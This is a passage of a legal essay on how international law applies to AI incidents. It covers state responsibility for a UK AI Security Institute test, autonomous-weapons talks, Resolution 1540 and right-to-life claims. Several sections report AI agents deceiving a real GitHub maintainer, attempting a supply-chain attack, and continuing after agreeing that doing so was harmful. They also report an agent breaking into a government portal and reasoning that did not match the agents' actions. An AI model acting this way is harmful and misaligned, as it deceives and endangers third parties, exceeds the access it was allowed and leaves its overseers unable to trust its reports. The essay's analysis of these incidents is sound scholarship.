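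The method is also a problem, because a new reading of the Articles does not bind states unless they accept it as custom. *Treaty-Following AI* concedes that all of its options involve new law to some degree. It cites, as a sign of emerging practice, a 2022 report in which government experts affirm that every internationally wrongful act involving autonomous weapons entails the state's responsibility. This is weak evidence, because an act is internationally wrongful only if it is already attributable to a state.

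Jaemin Lee doubts that the existing rules of attribution can apply to fully autonomous AI, because there may be no conduct to attribute if no human takes part in a decision. The July runs were not fully autonomous, because people set the task, built the environment and ended the runs, and the agents chose only the method. Lee's doubt would have more force if a government's AI agent set its own tasks or kept running long after its operators had lost track of it. Someone would still have started it, but the time between that decision and the harm might be so long that the dispute would be about causation rather than attribution.

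There is a good case for attributing the agents' conduct in the Institute's runs to the United Kingdom under any of these theories except one that requires a human decision behind each step. The choice of theory matters more for deciding what exactly the United Kingdom did and whose knowledge counts.

### Whose intention?

Attribution would not be enough if the obligation required intention. Russell Buchan's 2026 work discusses this problem for the ban on the use of force between states. In a related case, *Oil Platforms* (2003), the ICJ rejected the United States' claim that it had acted in self-defence against Iran. One incident was a missile strike on a US-flagged tanker. The Court observed that, on the United States' own account of where the missile came from, it could not have been aimed at that particular ship. It also found no proof that whoever laid a mine that struck another ship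 had specifically intended to harm US vessels.

*Oil Platforms* concerned an "armed attack", the condition for self-defence, and does not establish that every unlawful use of force must be intentional. The Institute's agents damaged nothing, so the ban on force is hardly relevant to what happened in July. It would be relevant if a government's agent shut down a foreign power grid to finish an exercise. The victim state would then have to deal with the fact that no official had wanted the shutdown.

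If the agent is a tool, the relevant knowledge is that of the Institute's staff, who learned of the attack on 28 July. If the agent is comparable to an official, a court might have to ask what the agent itself knew. SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* (2026) reports that the agent's written reasoning treated its surroundings as real at some points and as part of the test at others. The Institute could not establish whether the agent had recognised that it was deceiving real people.

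The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* (2026) describes later experiments in which the Institute gave Mythos 5 a summary of its actions up to a certain point and let it continue from there. Researchers repeatedly edited the summary to make clear that the target was a real person with no connection to the test, but the rate of attacks did not fall. When they asked the model whether continuing would be harmful, it agreed that it would but continued anyway.

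This would be strong evidence of intention from a human official, but it is weaker here because the model often justified the attack by concluding, wrongly, that the target was simulated. The Institute found "significant inconsistency" between the model's actions and the justifications it gave for them. The written reasoning can prove a guilty mind only if it reflects whatever produced the behaviour, and these results give reason to doubt that it does. The results also come from reruns with altered text, so they show how the model tends to behave rather than what happened in July.

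The experiments may matter more for later tests, because people now know the risk. Kumari (2026), in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*, reports figures from an analysis Anthropic published on 23 October. When the company restarted the run from a particular point, Mythos 5 launched the GitHub attack 83 per cent of the time, compared with 0 to 13 per cent for three other models. In July the Institute could say that it had not expected anything so severe, but an official who repeated the test under the same conditions after October could no longer say that. International law has no general rule on whether knowingly taking such a risk amounts to intention, so the answer would depend on the obligation.

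### Causation and the defence of lost control

Under the Articles, a claimant does not have to prove causation as a separate general requirement. But some obligations contain a causal element, and causation also matters for the remedy, since under Article 31 a state must repair the injury its wrongful act caused.

AISI names several causes of the July attack, including the agents' persistence, the difficulty of the task, the open internet connection and the lack of purpose-built monitoring. In some runs, staff had also set up the prompt wrongly, so the exercise appeared to have no solution within the rules. This error cannot fully explain the misbehaviour, because agents also misbehaved in some runs where they had the instructions they needed. Anthropic's training of the model probably contributed too, since the other models behaved very differently when given the same starting point.

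Even if a company's faulty model contributed to the harm, the United Kingdom could expect to owe full reparation for its own wrong. In the *Corfu Channel* case, Albania had to pay for the damage to the British ships although someone else may have laid the mines. The Commission concludes from this and similar cases that a state does not generally owe less reparation when another party helped to cause the harm, unless that party is the victim and was at fault. A state that paid in full could try to recover the money from the company under domestic law.

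The government might argue that it had lost control and plead *force majeure*, which Article 23 recognises. This is an irresistible force or unforeseen event that is beyond the state's control and makes it materially impossible to comply with an obligation. A storm that drives a military aircraft across a border is a standard example, and an agent that ignores every command might look similar.

A state cannot use this defence, however, if its own conduct brought about the situation or if it accepted the risk. The Commission's commentary also rules out the defence in cases of neglect, even where the resulting injury was accidental. The Institute had deliberately opened the internet connection and disabled the filters, and it admits that it did not reassess the risk quickly enough as models improved. Most governments that deliberately run powerful agents would face the same objection. Loss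 of control is a better defence for a state whose system was sabotaged by someone else, at least if the state had protected the system properly.

### A state actor, but probably no breach

Even with attribution settled, it is hard to name an obligation that the United Kingdom broke. A state ran the Institute's agents, unlike the Medicare agent, which entered a foreign government's server. But the main target of the Institute's agents was a private software project, and they did not get in. Anyone may propose a change to an open-source project, and the maintainer refused the one the agents proposed. Even the African Union's strict view of sovereignty would offer little basis for a claim. The agents did violate GitHub's terms of service, but those terms are a contract with a company rather than an obligation under international law.

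International law also has no general prohibition of attempts. Under Article 14, a state breaches an obligation to prevent an event only when the event occurs. If the maintainer had accepted the code, it could have infected computers in many countries, perhaps including some in government offices. The United Kingdom could then have relied on its position that sovereignty is not a separate rule against cyber intrusions. France or a member of the African Union would have rejected that position. Either would have had a much stronger claim than Australia has against the United States, because it would not have had to show that a company's conduct counts as a state's.

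A further obstacle is that the agents deceived private individuals. Under diplomatic protection, a state may take up the claim of a national whom another state has injured. Türkiye could in principle do this for Demir, who lost some time and, for a while, his confidence in his own judgement. But Demir would normally have to try the British courts first, and Türkiye would need an internationally wrongful act to complain of. A foreign government body does not breach the general rules discussed here merely by lying online. Whether human rights law protects someone in Demir's position is a separate question.

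If Demir sued the United Kingdom in the United States instead, he would face state immunity, the rule that generally protects a government from being sued in another country's courts. In 2017 a US appeals court dismissed a claim by a Maryland resident who alleged that Ethiopia had infected his computer with spyware. The court held that the exception for wrongs committed in the United States did not apply because part of the wrong took place abroad. The Institute ran its agents from its own research systems, so a claim over their messages would face the same difficulty.

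The Institute did much of what international law would require of a state responsible for a wrongful act. It stopped the runs, told GitHub what had happened and helped to remove what the agents had left behind. It made the incident public on 4 August, one week after discovering it, and announced tighter network controls and live monitoring of future tests. Under the law of state responsibility, these steps would count as cessation and perhaps as guarantees of non-repetition. The Institute took them voluntarily and could do so without conceding that the United Kingdom had broken any rule.

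## Autonomous weapons talks and Resolution 1540: what security law assumes about the wrongdoer

Although a British government body ran the agents in the July tests, it was hard to name an obligation that the United Kingdom had broken. Weapons law is a natural place to look for one. Governments have spent more than a decade discussing weapons that attack without anyone approving the strike, and older treaties cover chemical and biological weapons. This body of law does not presuppose a state that arms itself or attacks another, so the gap argument is wrong to dismiss it for that reason. Weapons law does, however, have difficulty with harm that nobody intended.

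### The talks on autonomous weapons

The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with 128 parties. Its protocols ban or restrict particular weapons, such as mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. A person switches on a lethal autonomous weapon, which then selects targets from sensor data and attacks them. The person may not know exactly what it will hit, or when. News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains that such a weapon need not look like a robot soldier. Some of these weapons use no AI.

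In 2023 the parties told a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) to agree on the elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature" (United Nations, 2025), which left open whether the instrument would be legally binding. The group met for 30 days over three years and worked from a "rolling text" that its chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, drafted and kept revising. It adopted its report by consensus in the early hours of 5 September 2026, though the official date is 4 September because the chair had stopped the clock.

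France reminded the other delegations the day before that the report is not a treaty, according to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic transcript of the session. Türkiye stated for the record that the text creates no new obligations and that the word "must" in it only reflects duties a state already has.

The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the draft of 18 December, describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as at least one weapon that works as a unit with other technology. The combination must be able to identify, select and engage a target by itself, with no operator stepping in along the way. A system still counts if an operator set the target parameters beforehand, or if it only damages objects. The September 2026 definition, as quoted in InfoCom's Greek news report *ΟΗΕ* (2026), similarly covers one or more weapons that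 can work together to identify, select and engage a target by force without human intervention.

Shortly before the adoption, the chair explained, according to a United Nations transcript, that the words "is capable of" in this definition govern everything that follows them. A system's intended purpose and primary function do not matter, and the group had considered proposals framed in those terms but did not adopt them. He also distinguished between a particular formation selected by the attacking personnel and a class of targets from which the system chooses. A system given only a class of targets still falls within the definition.

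The December draft calls for "context-appropriate human judgement and control" and lists ways to ensure it. States should limit how long, over what area and how often a weapon can attack on its own. They should also ensure that it cannot significantly change its mission parameters without a human, and that someone can deactivate it in time or it can disable itself. Engineers trying to prevent loss of control over a civilian system would recognize many of these measures. The draft confirms that humanitarian law, the law governing armed conflict, binds states, parties to a conflict and individuals, "not machines". It also takes private actors into account, because states must take all appropriate steps to prevent and suppress violations by people or on territory under their jurisdiction.

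The September report kept the requirement of human control and judgement, but states had removed much else. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) blames "certain states", including Russia and the United States, for insisting on late changes. The final version no longer refers to design and development, or to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. It also covers only compliance with humanitarian law, whereas earlier drafts referred to international law generally. The chair had already dropped a paragraph on manufacturing, because some delegations rejected "shall" as treaty language and "should" might have weakened existing duties. The passages removed were probably the most useful ones for loss of control, since people's ability to stop a system depends largely on how its developer built it.

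The CCW's Review Conference had to decide what to do with the text. News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that it agreed, early on 21 November, to give the expert group two more years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted a binding instrument by the end of 2026, and in October 163 states had supported a call for negotiations in a committee of the General Assembly.

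Any one state can block a decision under the CCW, and The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026) names the United States, Russia and Israel as opponents of binding rules. Russia had said at a preparatory meeting in September that it saw no convincing case for new restrictions and that each state should choose its own methods of human control (United Nations, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*). Until the parties agree on more, the same humanitarian law applies to autonomous weapons as to any other weapon.

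### Would an escaped civilian model count?

The definition's verbs, taken alone, seem to fit the Medicare breach. OpenAI's agent identified a portal, selected it after another source had blocked the agent, and broke in without human intervention. The emphasis on capability also seems to help the definition fit, because it makes OpenAI's peaceful purpose in building the model irrelevant.

The definition nevertheless excludes the agent, because the agent used no force in the ordinary sense and the definition covers only systems that are weapons or include one. The CCW does not define weapons in general. Lawyers usually consider what an object was designed, intended or used for, and the *Tallinn Manual 2.0* defines cyber weapons in much the same way. Purpose therefore still helps determine what counts as a weapon, even though the chair excluded it from one part of the definition. A language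 model that a company trains to look up health statistics is not a weapon under this approach.

The answer might be different if an escaped model took over an armed drone. Together they could identify, select and engage a target, and on the chair's reading it would not matter that nobody had designed the combination for this. But the rules that go with the definition would still be hard to apply. They restrict the use of autonomous weapons in armed conflict, which humanitarian law recognises only between states or where an organised armed group is fighting. A model acting on its own in peacetime is neither a state nor an organised armed group, and no person would be using the drone. The state that owned the drone might be at fault for securing it badly, but that would be so whether or not the combination met the definition.

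The talks do cover one kind of loss of control, in which an army's own autonomous weapon begins to attack targets outside the class its operators set. The December draft prohibits the use of such a weapon if its effects "cannot be anticipated and limited" as humanitarian law requires. Attributing military AI to the state is comparatively easy, and nobody has to search for a purpose, because the army acquired the weapon to attack.

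### The purpose test in chemical and biological weapons law

The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 explicitly relies on intended purpose to define chemical weapons. Under Article II, a toxic chemical is a chemical weapon unless someone intends it for a purpose the convention permits, such as industry, farming, medicine or research, and its type and quantity fit that purpose. Lawyers call this the general purpose criterion. Chlorine is therefore legal in a waterworks but is a chemical weapon in a barrel bomb. The test also covers poisons invented after the convention was drafted, and it lets industry keep using toxic chemicals. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 similarly bans germs and toxins in types and quantities that have no peaceful justification.

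In 1984 gas escaped from a pesticide factory in Bhopal, India, and killed thousands of people. Even if the Chemical Weapons Convention had existed then, it would not have applied, because the company held the gas to make pesticide and the leak did not change that purpose.

In 1979 anthrax escaped by accident from a Soviet military facility in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. The Soviet Union was in breach of the Biological Weapons Convention because its military was producing anthrax as a weapon, and it would have been in breach even if none had leaked.

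An escaped civilian model is like the gas at Bhopal in that the purpose that counts is that of whoever makes or keeps it. Both before and during the breach, OpenAI's purpose was to train a model on public information. The agent's own aim would not count, because the treaties are concerned with the people who hold a weapon, and here the agent would be the weapon. The experiments with Mythos 5 also suggest that an agent's aim would be hard to prove. Even if a court accepted evidence of it, the Medicare agent was apparently trying only to finish its task, which is not a hostile purpose.

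The test does have an objective side. A government with tonnes of nerve agent cannot defend itself by calling them research material, because the quantity is far too large for research. A similar rule for AI might require a developer to justify a model whose capabilities had no peaceful use. However, few capabilities would fail such a test. Defenders as well as attackers need to find software flaws, in their case to repair them, and many customers want agents that work unsupervised for long periods. It is also much harder to say how much general ability would be excessive for a software company.

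Under Article VI of the Chemical Weapons Convention, states must declare plants that handle certain listed chemicals and open many of them to international inspectors, even when the owners have only peaceful aims. States could adopt similar rules for AI data centres. But the inspectors verify that nobody diverts the chemicals to weapons, so a plant with dangerously worn valves could pass inspection.

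### Private wrongdoers and Resolution 1540

The purpose test applies to private holders as well as governments. Article IV of the Biological Weapons Convention requires each party to "prohibit and prevent" the development, production and possession of biological weapons anywhere under its jurisdiction or control. Article VII of the Chemical Weapons Convention requires each party to prohibit people and companies on its territory from doing anything the convention forbids states to do. The party must make such acts crimes, including when its nationals commit them abroad.

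Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese sect that released sarin in the Tokyo underground in 1995, did not act for any state. The Chemical Weapons Convention nevertheless requires its parties to outlaw what the sect did. This is an obligation of result, so a party without such a law would be in breach even if nobody on its territory had ever made a chemical weapon.

These treaties bind only the states that have joined them. In April 2004, soon after the exposure of the network through which the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan had sold nuclear technology, the UN Security Council imposed similar duties on every UN member. Resolution 1540 is binding because the Council adopted it under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, its part on threats to the peace. The resolution's main requirements are these:

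- States must not support non-state actors that try to obtain nuclear, chemical or biological weapons.
- They must adopt and enforce effective laws that forbid such actors to make, acquire, possess or use these weapons.
- They must control related materials through accounting, physical protection, border checks and export controls.

The resolution defines a non-state actor as an individual or entity not acting under the lawful authority of any state. A private AI company would normally meet this part of the definition. Arms control therefore does not require a state wrongdoer in the sense of a state that made or used the weapon. A state is still ultimately responsible, but for its own failure to legislate or supervise, even when the danger comes entirely from a private laboratory.

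The absence of a hostile purpose is a bigger obstacle to applying these instruments than the absence of a state. If a private group with no links to any government used an AI model to design a nerve agent, and then made some to kill people, Article VII and Resolution 1540 would apply. Neither applies to the UK tests, in which a state organ ran agents that attacked strangers, because nobody involved held a weapon or had a hostile purpose. A narrower problem is that language models are not among the objects these instruments cover.

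Lawmakers could avoid the purpose test, and Resolution 1540 partly does so. Its "related materials" include technology that *could* be used to make the weapons, if it is covered by a multilateral treaty or arrangement or is on a national control list. If a state put certain AI models on its list, it would arguably have to secure them under the resolution even if their developer was blameless. That duty would help prevent theft, and perhaps help stop a model from copying itself out of the company's servers. But it would cover only models useful for making nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, not an agent good at breaking into statistics portals. A general rule would have to be based on what AI systems can do or how companies build them, as proposals for a new AI treaty try to do.

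### A threat to the peace without a wrongdoer

The Security Council could in theory require every state to control its AI developers without waiting for a treaty, as it did for weapons of mass destruction in Resolution 1540. Some governments objected in 2004 that the Council was legislating for the whole world, but the resolution passed unanimously and is still in force.

The Council must determine under Article 39 that there is a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression before it can impose binding measures under Chapter VII. An act of aggression requires an aggressor, but a threat to the peace can exist without a wrongdoer or a broken rule, as the Council showed during the Ebola epidemic in West Africa. In Resolution 2177 of 18 September 2014, it determined that the extent of the outbreak was a threat to international peace and security. A virus has no purpose,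 and the Council accused no government of causing the outbreak. It worried that the epidemic could undo the worst-affected countries' progress in building peace and lead to unrest.

The Council could treat an AI system that nobody could stop as the same kind of threat. It could then act under Article 41, which allows it to order the interruption of "telegraphic, radio, and other means of communication". For example, it might require states to disconnect the data centres running the system. This power is the best answer in security law to the claim that there is no wrongdoer, because the Council could act without attributing the harm to anyone or finding that anyone intended it.

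Resolution 2177 is a weaker precedent for such an order than it looks, because the Council called on states, rather than ordering them, to send help and to lift travel restrictions that were isolating the affected countries. Liberia, Sierra Leone and Guinea, the worst affected, had asked for assistance, so the Council did not need to coerce their governments. A state whose leading AI company had lost control of a system might be much less cooperative if the remedy was to shut down its data centres.

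The veto is the main limit. A substantive resolution needs nine of the Council's 15 votes, and any of the five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) can veto it. A party to a dispute must abstain when the Council recommends how to settle it, but not when the Council acts under Chapter VII. The United States could therefore veto an order about an American company's model.

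The absence of a wrongdoer does not guarantee agreement either. In December 2021 Russia vetoed a draft Security Council resolution on climate change and security. In 2020 the Council took more than three months to support a ceasefire during the Covid-19 pandemic, largely because the United States and China, the two countries that dominate AI development, disagreed over a reference to the World Health Organization.

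Speakers warned the Council about the danger on 23 September 2026, at a meeting chaired by the French foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot. According to The Times of Israel's *AI chiefs warn UN Security Council of security risks*, they included Altman, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, Bengio and Clément Delangue, a co-founder of Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents had attacked in July. Bengio told the Council that it faced an "unprecedented threat" that none of its members could contain alone. Amodei asked for common standards for testing models, international reporting of serious incidents and agreements against using AI to develop biological weapons, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026). The last of these requests concerns misuse by people, and the conventions and Resolution 1540 already cover much of it.

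The meeting was a briefing, and press reports mention no resolution, vote or agreed statement. The members also disagreed widely about how to govern AI. China's ambassador, Fu Cong, called for stronger regulation, emergency response mechanisms and cross-border cooperation, and Barrot wanted an international framework. Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology adviser, opposed a global regulator and wanted cooperation to focus on sharing best practices. President Donald Trump had told the General Assembly the day before that he rejected any "globalist scheme to control" AI. As long as that remains US policy, the United States would probably veto a binding resolution on AI developers. It cannot veto a discussion, because the Council's agenda is a procedural matter on which any nine votes are enough.

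## The right-to-life argument: what human rights law assumes about the victim

*Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025) argues that the right to life in human rights treaties obliges states to regulate AI that could cause human extinction. Unlike a Security Council order on AI, these treaties are already in force. If the argument is right, governments owe this duty now, before anyone knows who the victims would be, and the gap argument is wrong about human rights law.

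### From precaution to a duty to regulate

The right to life is in Article 6 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights (ICCPR), the main worldwide treaty on such rights, and in Article 2 of the European Convention on Human Rights. In its simplest form it forbids a state to kill people arbitrarily. Like most international obligations, this prohibition binds states rather than companies, so it would apply to the UK's AI Security Institute but not to OpenAI. The UN's 2011 principles for business ask companies to respect human rights, but they are not legally binding. Druzin and colleagues rely instead on a state's further duty to protect people from threats that others create. Their argument has four steps:

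1. Precaution is a general principle of international law, and it applies beyond the environment. Where damage may be serious or irreversible, scientific uncertainty does not excuse delay.
2. The right to life obliges a state to protect people against threats to their lives, including threats from private companies.
3. The threat need not come from a human being, and the people in danger need not be on the state's territory.
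4. Experts disagree about whether AI could cause extinction but cannot rule it out, so states must regulate its development now.

The usual wording of the precautionary principle comes from the Rio Declaration of 1992, which is not binding, so the article cites two advisory opinions in which the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea applied the principle. In 2011 the tribunal's seabed chamber treated precaution as part of the due diligence a state owes when it sponsors a company that explores the deep seabed for minerals. The state must act on "plausible indications of potential risks" even when the evidence is insufficient. The chamber also saw a trend towards making the precautionary approach customary law. In May 2024 the full tribunal advised that states must apply the approach to greenhouse gas emissions that pollute the sea, without waiting for scientific certainty.

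*Tătar v. Romania* (2009) brought precaution into European human rights law. A father and son lived near a gold-processing plant at Baia Mare, where a dam burst in 2000 and released water containing cyanide. The European Court of Human Rights was not convinced that the cyanide had made the son's asthma worse. It still held that Romania had breached the right to private and family life, because the authorities had failed to assess the risks properly and to inform the public. It cited the Rio principle in support. In a 2017 advisory opinion, the Inter-American Court of Human Rights applied precaution to the right to life in cases where there may be serious and irreversible damage to the environment.

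The duty to protect life is the best-established part of the argument. In *Öneryıldız v. Turkey* (2004), the European Court of Human Rights held Turkey responsible for failing to prevent a methane explosion at an Istanbul rubbish tip that killed 39 people. The court has since applied the same principles to a reservoir and to other dangerous activities. A state must regulate how such an activity is licensed, run, secured and supervised, whether a public body or a company carries it out. The Human Rights Committee, which monitors the ICCPR, takes a similar view in General Comment 36, its guidance on the right to life. States must exercise due diligence against reasonably foreseeable threats to life, and can be in breach even if nobody dies.

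For threats that do not come from people, the article cites *Budayeva v. Russia* (2008), which concerned a mudslide, and the Committee's guidance also lists diseases. If a state has to protect people from mudslides and diseases, it would be strange to exclude a misaligned AI system because no human directs it. For people abroad, the article relies on the 2017 Inter-American opinion, which accepts that a state can be responsible for significant damage to people outside its territory if the activity that caused the damage began within it.

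Druzin and colleagues conclude that states must keep assessing the risks of AI and adopt laws to control them, but they leave open what those laws should contain. They add that if an AI system killed people without ending humanity, the state would have to investigate and prosecute those responsible for it.

### Precaution outside environmental law

Nearly all the authority for the precautionary step concerns the environment, including both of the tribunal's opinions, *Tătar* and the Inter-American opinion. General Comment 36 endorses a precautionary approach in a passage on environmental degradation and climate change. The article itself cites a contrary argument, made by Arie Trouwborst in 2007, that precaution in general international law is restricted to the environment.

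Druzin and colleagues answer that precaution has always been about protecting people, since the Rio Declaration puts human beings at the centre of its concerns, and that states already use it in public health. But the health examples offer limited support. The World Trade Organization's agreement on food safety and animal and plant health allows but does not require members to take provisional measures when the evidence is insufficient. EU courts have extended precaution to health and consumer safety as a principle of EU law, which binds only the EU and its members. In 2006, a trade panel declined to decide whether precaution is a general principle of international law.

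Lawyers also disagree about whether precaution requires states to act or merely permits them to. James Crawford gives the weaker reading in a standard textbook, where the principle justifies a government in regulating before the evidence is clear. That reading would help a country defend its AI restrictions against a trade complaint, but would be no use against a country that had decided not to regulate. The Brazilian judge Antônio Augusto Cançado Trindade thought precaution could oblige states to act, and the seabed chamber's opinion supports him, though only for states that sponsor mining.

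The article also favors requiring developers to prove that their systems are safe before selling them, because developers know most about the danger. It concedes that this reversal of the burden of proof lacks sufficient international support. In *Pulp Mills* (2010), a dispute between Argentina and Uruguay over a factory on their border river, the ICJ said that a precautionary approach does not by itself reverse the burden.

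Some critics object to precaution on policy grounds. John McGinnis argues that regulation should wait until governments know more, because AI's benefits are certain and substantial while there is no consensus that the existential danger exists. The article cites Cass Sunstein in reply, a well-known critic of the precautionary principle who still accepts it for catastrophic risks to which nobody can assign a probability. This is a good answer to McGinnis, but it does not show that states have accepted a legal obligation to take precautions.

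The argument can work without a general principle of precaution. The duty to protect life already covers foreseeable threats. A court could treat precaution as part of the care this duty requires, as the seabed chamber did with states' duties over mining. The dispute would then be about how much evidence of danger is needed before the duty applies.

### How likely must the danger be?

The strict test comes from *Osman v. United Kingdom* (1998), in which a teacher who had become obsessed with a pupil shot him and killed his father. The Strasbourg court asked whether the police knew, or ought to have known, of a "real and immediate risk" to the life of an identified person, and found that they did not. No one could meet that test for human extinction, because it threatens no particular person and has no date.

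Druzin and colleagues consider the test too narrow for threats to society at large, and they have a point. *Osman* concerned when the police must act to protect a particular person. A government that licenses a chemical plant has to regulate it without knowing whom an explosion would kill. The article also relies on *Billy v. Australia* (2022), in which the Human Rights Committee considered a threat to life from rising seas 10 to 15 years ahead. But the Committee found no breach of the right to life, partly because Australia still had time to protect the islanders. In *Öneryıldız*, the state's duty existed before the explosion, but the court ruled afterwards. These cases give little guidance on how a court would treat a danger that has never materialised.

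The European Court of Human Rights gave its most recent guidance on Article 2, the right to life, in a judgment on climate change, *Case of Verein KlimaSeniorinnen Schweiz and Others v. Switzerland* (2024). Article 2 applies only if there is a "real and imminent" risk to life. A risk is real if the threat is serious, genuine and "sufficiently ascertainable", and imminent if the threat is close in place and time. The court was willing to apply this test flexibly to climate change, because there is a grave risk that its effects will be irreversible and they are likely to become more frequent and severe. It did not decide whether Article 2 applied to the case, and relied instead on Article 8, the right to private and family life.

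A claim about AI could use the same flexibility where the feared harm is irreversible, but it would have more trouble showing that the threat is ascertainable. The court had evidence that heatwaves had already caused tens of thousands of early deaths in Europe since 2000. For extinction by AI, the article offers the warnings of prominent researchers and a 2022 survey in which over a third of respondents thought AI could cause a catastrophe as bad as nuclear war this century. The survey shows that the fear is respectable, but it doesn't establish how probable the event is. A government could also point out that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* judged in February that systems then lacked the capabilities for an extreme loss of control.

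A narrower claim would be more likely to succeed. After the summer of 2026, no government that hosts an AI developer can say it could not foresee an agent breaking into someone's computers. Neither the Medicare breach nor the UK test runs put a life in danger, but an agent that disabled a hospital's systems might. A court could assess this threat much more easily than the threat of extinction. The narrower claim could also lead to much of the regulation that Druzin and colleagues want, since licensing, security and supervision would help prevent both an attack on a hospital and extinction.

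### Who counts as a victim

Under Article 34 of the European Convention, an applicant must claim to be the victim of a violation. The Convention does not allow an *actio popularis*, a lawsuit that anyone may bring in the public interest. The court accepts people as victims of a future violation only in highly exceptional circumstances. These applicants must produce convincing evidence, not just suspicion or conjecture, that a violation will probably affect them personally.

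*KlimaSeniorinnen* shows how hard it is to decide who counts as a victim when a danger affects everybody. Four older Swiss women and an association with more than 2,000 female members, whose average age was 73, complained that Switzerland was doing too little about climate change. The European Court of Human Rights observed that almost anyone could claim a legitimate interest in ending the danger, so requiring one would not limit who could sue. It therefore held that individual applicants must be exposed to the effects of climate change with high intensity and must have a pressing need for individual protection because reasonable measures to reduce the harm are absent or inadequate.

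None of the four women met these requirements. The court accepted that older women are especially vulnerable to heat and that heatwaves had affected the applicants' quality of life. But it found that none had a critical medical condition that the measures available in Switzerland, or reasonable precautions of their own, could not relieve. One had asthma but had never consulted a doctor about heatwaves.

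The association succeeded. The court held that an association may bring a climate case if it is lawfully established, exists to defend the human rights of its members or others affected, and can genuinely represent people who face specific threats to their lives, health or well-being. It does not have to show that any of those people would individually qualify as a victim. The court also found that Switzerland had breached Article 8, in part because it had not set a national limit on its remaining emissions. *Climate change litigation and the boundaries of victim Status in ECHR law*, a later academic assessment, welcomes the access the judgment gives associations but concludes that it effectively excludes individuals.

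Someone afraid of extinction by AI would have a weaker claim to be a victim than the four women had. The women belonged to a group that suffers more from heat than most, but extinction would affect everyone equally. People near a dangerous installation can sometimes complain before an accident. In *Hardy and Maile* (2012) the court accepted that Article 8 applied to two residents who feared an accident at liquefied gas terminals in a Welsh harbour, though they lost on the merits. They lived close to the terminals, whereas living near a data centre does not make anyone more likely to be harmed by the AI system that runs there.

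An association of people worried about AI could try to follow the Swiss one. However, the court tied its new rule closely to climate change. It relied on widespread international recognition that climate change is a problem for all humanity, and on the Aarhus Convention of 1998, which gives environmental associations access to the courts. AI lacks both that recognition and a similar treaty. The association would also have to name the specific threat its members face, which raises the problem of evidence again. Its chances would be better if its members were, for example, hospital patients who depended on computers that misaligned agents had already attacked.

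### People in another country

On the same day in April 2024, the European Court of Human Rights decided whether a state owes human rights duties to people abroad whom its policies endanger. In *Case of Duarte Agostinho and Others against Portugal and 32 Others* (2024), six young people from Portugal complained that European states were not reducing their emissions fast enough. They had decided to act after the 2017 wildfires, which killed over 60 people within an hour's drive of some of the applicants' homes.

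Article 1 of the Convention requires each state to secure the rights of everyone within its "jurisdiction", which normally means people on its territory. A state can also have jurisdiction abroad, chiefly where it controls an area, usually after military action, or where its agents have power over a person, for example in custody. The applicants argued that a state should also have jurisdiction where it controls a person's interests under the Convention, because a government that permits emissions knows they will harm people elsewhere.

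The court rejected this test because jurisdiction abroad requires control over the person, not over the person's interests. It accepted that states have ultimate control over emissions from their territory, that these emissions contribute to harm abroad, and that climate change is "of a truly existential nature for humankind", but it found that these facts did not establish jurisdiction. The court thought that accepting the test would make states owe duties to people almost anywhere in the world and turn the Convention into a global climate treaty. It also rejected the complaint against Portugal, because the applicants had not first gone to the Portuguese courts.

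Columbia Law School's *On the Duarte Agostinho Decision* (2024) agrees that the ruling fits the earlier cases but denies that it was inevitable, since the European Court of Human Rights does not normally send hopeless applications to its Grand Chamber. Verfassungsblog's *States’ Extraterritorial Jurisdiction for Climate-Related Impacts* (2024) criticises the ruling for leaving a gap and for differing from the approach of the Inter-American Court and the UN Committee on the Rights of the Child. The European Court's response to this difference was that these bodies use another notion of jurisdiction, which it does not recognise.

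Suppose that a company trains a dangerous model in France and a woman in Portugal fears for her life. France does not control her, so under *Duarte Agostinho* it has no Convention obligations to her, however badly it supervises the company. Her lawyers could argue that her case is different because a company trains a model in data centres that a government can find and inspect. The court had noted that emissions come from basic activities such as transport and farming and mostly cannot be traced to particular dangerous installations. But this argument answers only one of the court's concerns, because a system that spread over the internet could harm people anywhere, and France would still have no control over the woman.

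She could complain against Portugal. The court thought its ruling left no gap in protection, because every state answers to its own people for its share of global emissions. That reasoning does not apply to AI. Portugal has emissions to cut, but it may have no company that trains such models. She could complain if Portugal had left its hospitals' computers insecure, but Portugal cannot license or inspect a laboratory in France.

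If the company trained the model in California, the Strasbourg court could not hear a complaint against the host state, because the United States is not a party to the European Convention. The United States has ratified the ICCPR, and General Comment 36 supports the Portuguese woman's position on jurisdiction. According to the Committee, states must regulate activities on their territory, including those of companies, that have a direct and reasonably foreseeable impact on the right to life of people abroad. But the Committee's comments are not binding, and the United States has long maintained that the Covenant protects only people on US territory. It also has not joined the protocol that allows individuals to complain to the Committee.

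Sinan Can Demir, the student in Texas whom the UK institute's agents tried to deceive, has the same problem in reverse. The United Kingdom is a party to the European Convention, but it had no control over him. He might cite *Wieder and Guarnieri v. United Kingdom* (2023), where the court accepted jurisdiction over the surveillance of two people abroad because the interception took place in Britain. Even then he would have to show a serious interference with his private life. An argument on a software project's page hardly amounts to that, and there was no threat to his life.

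### A duty without a claimant

The legal duty applies even without an identifiable victim, because human rights law, like the law of state responsibility, separates the question of whether a state has breached a duty from the question of who may complain about it. Article 34 determines who may apply to the Strasbourg court but does not limit states' duties. A state that hosts a dangerous AI developer and does nothing about it may therefore already be in breach towards its own population, even though no individual could yet bring a successful complaint.

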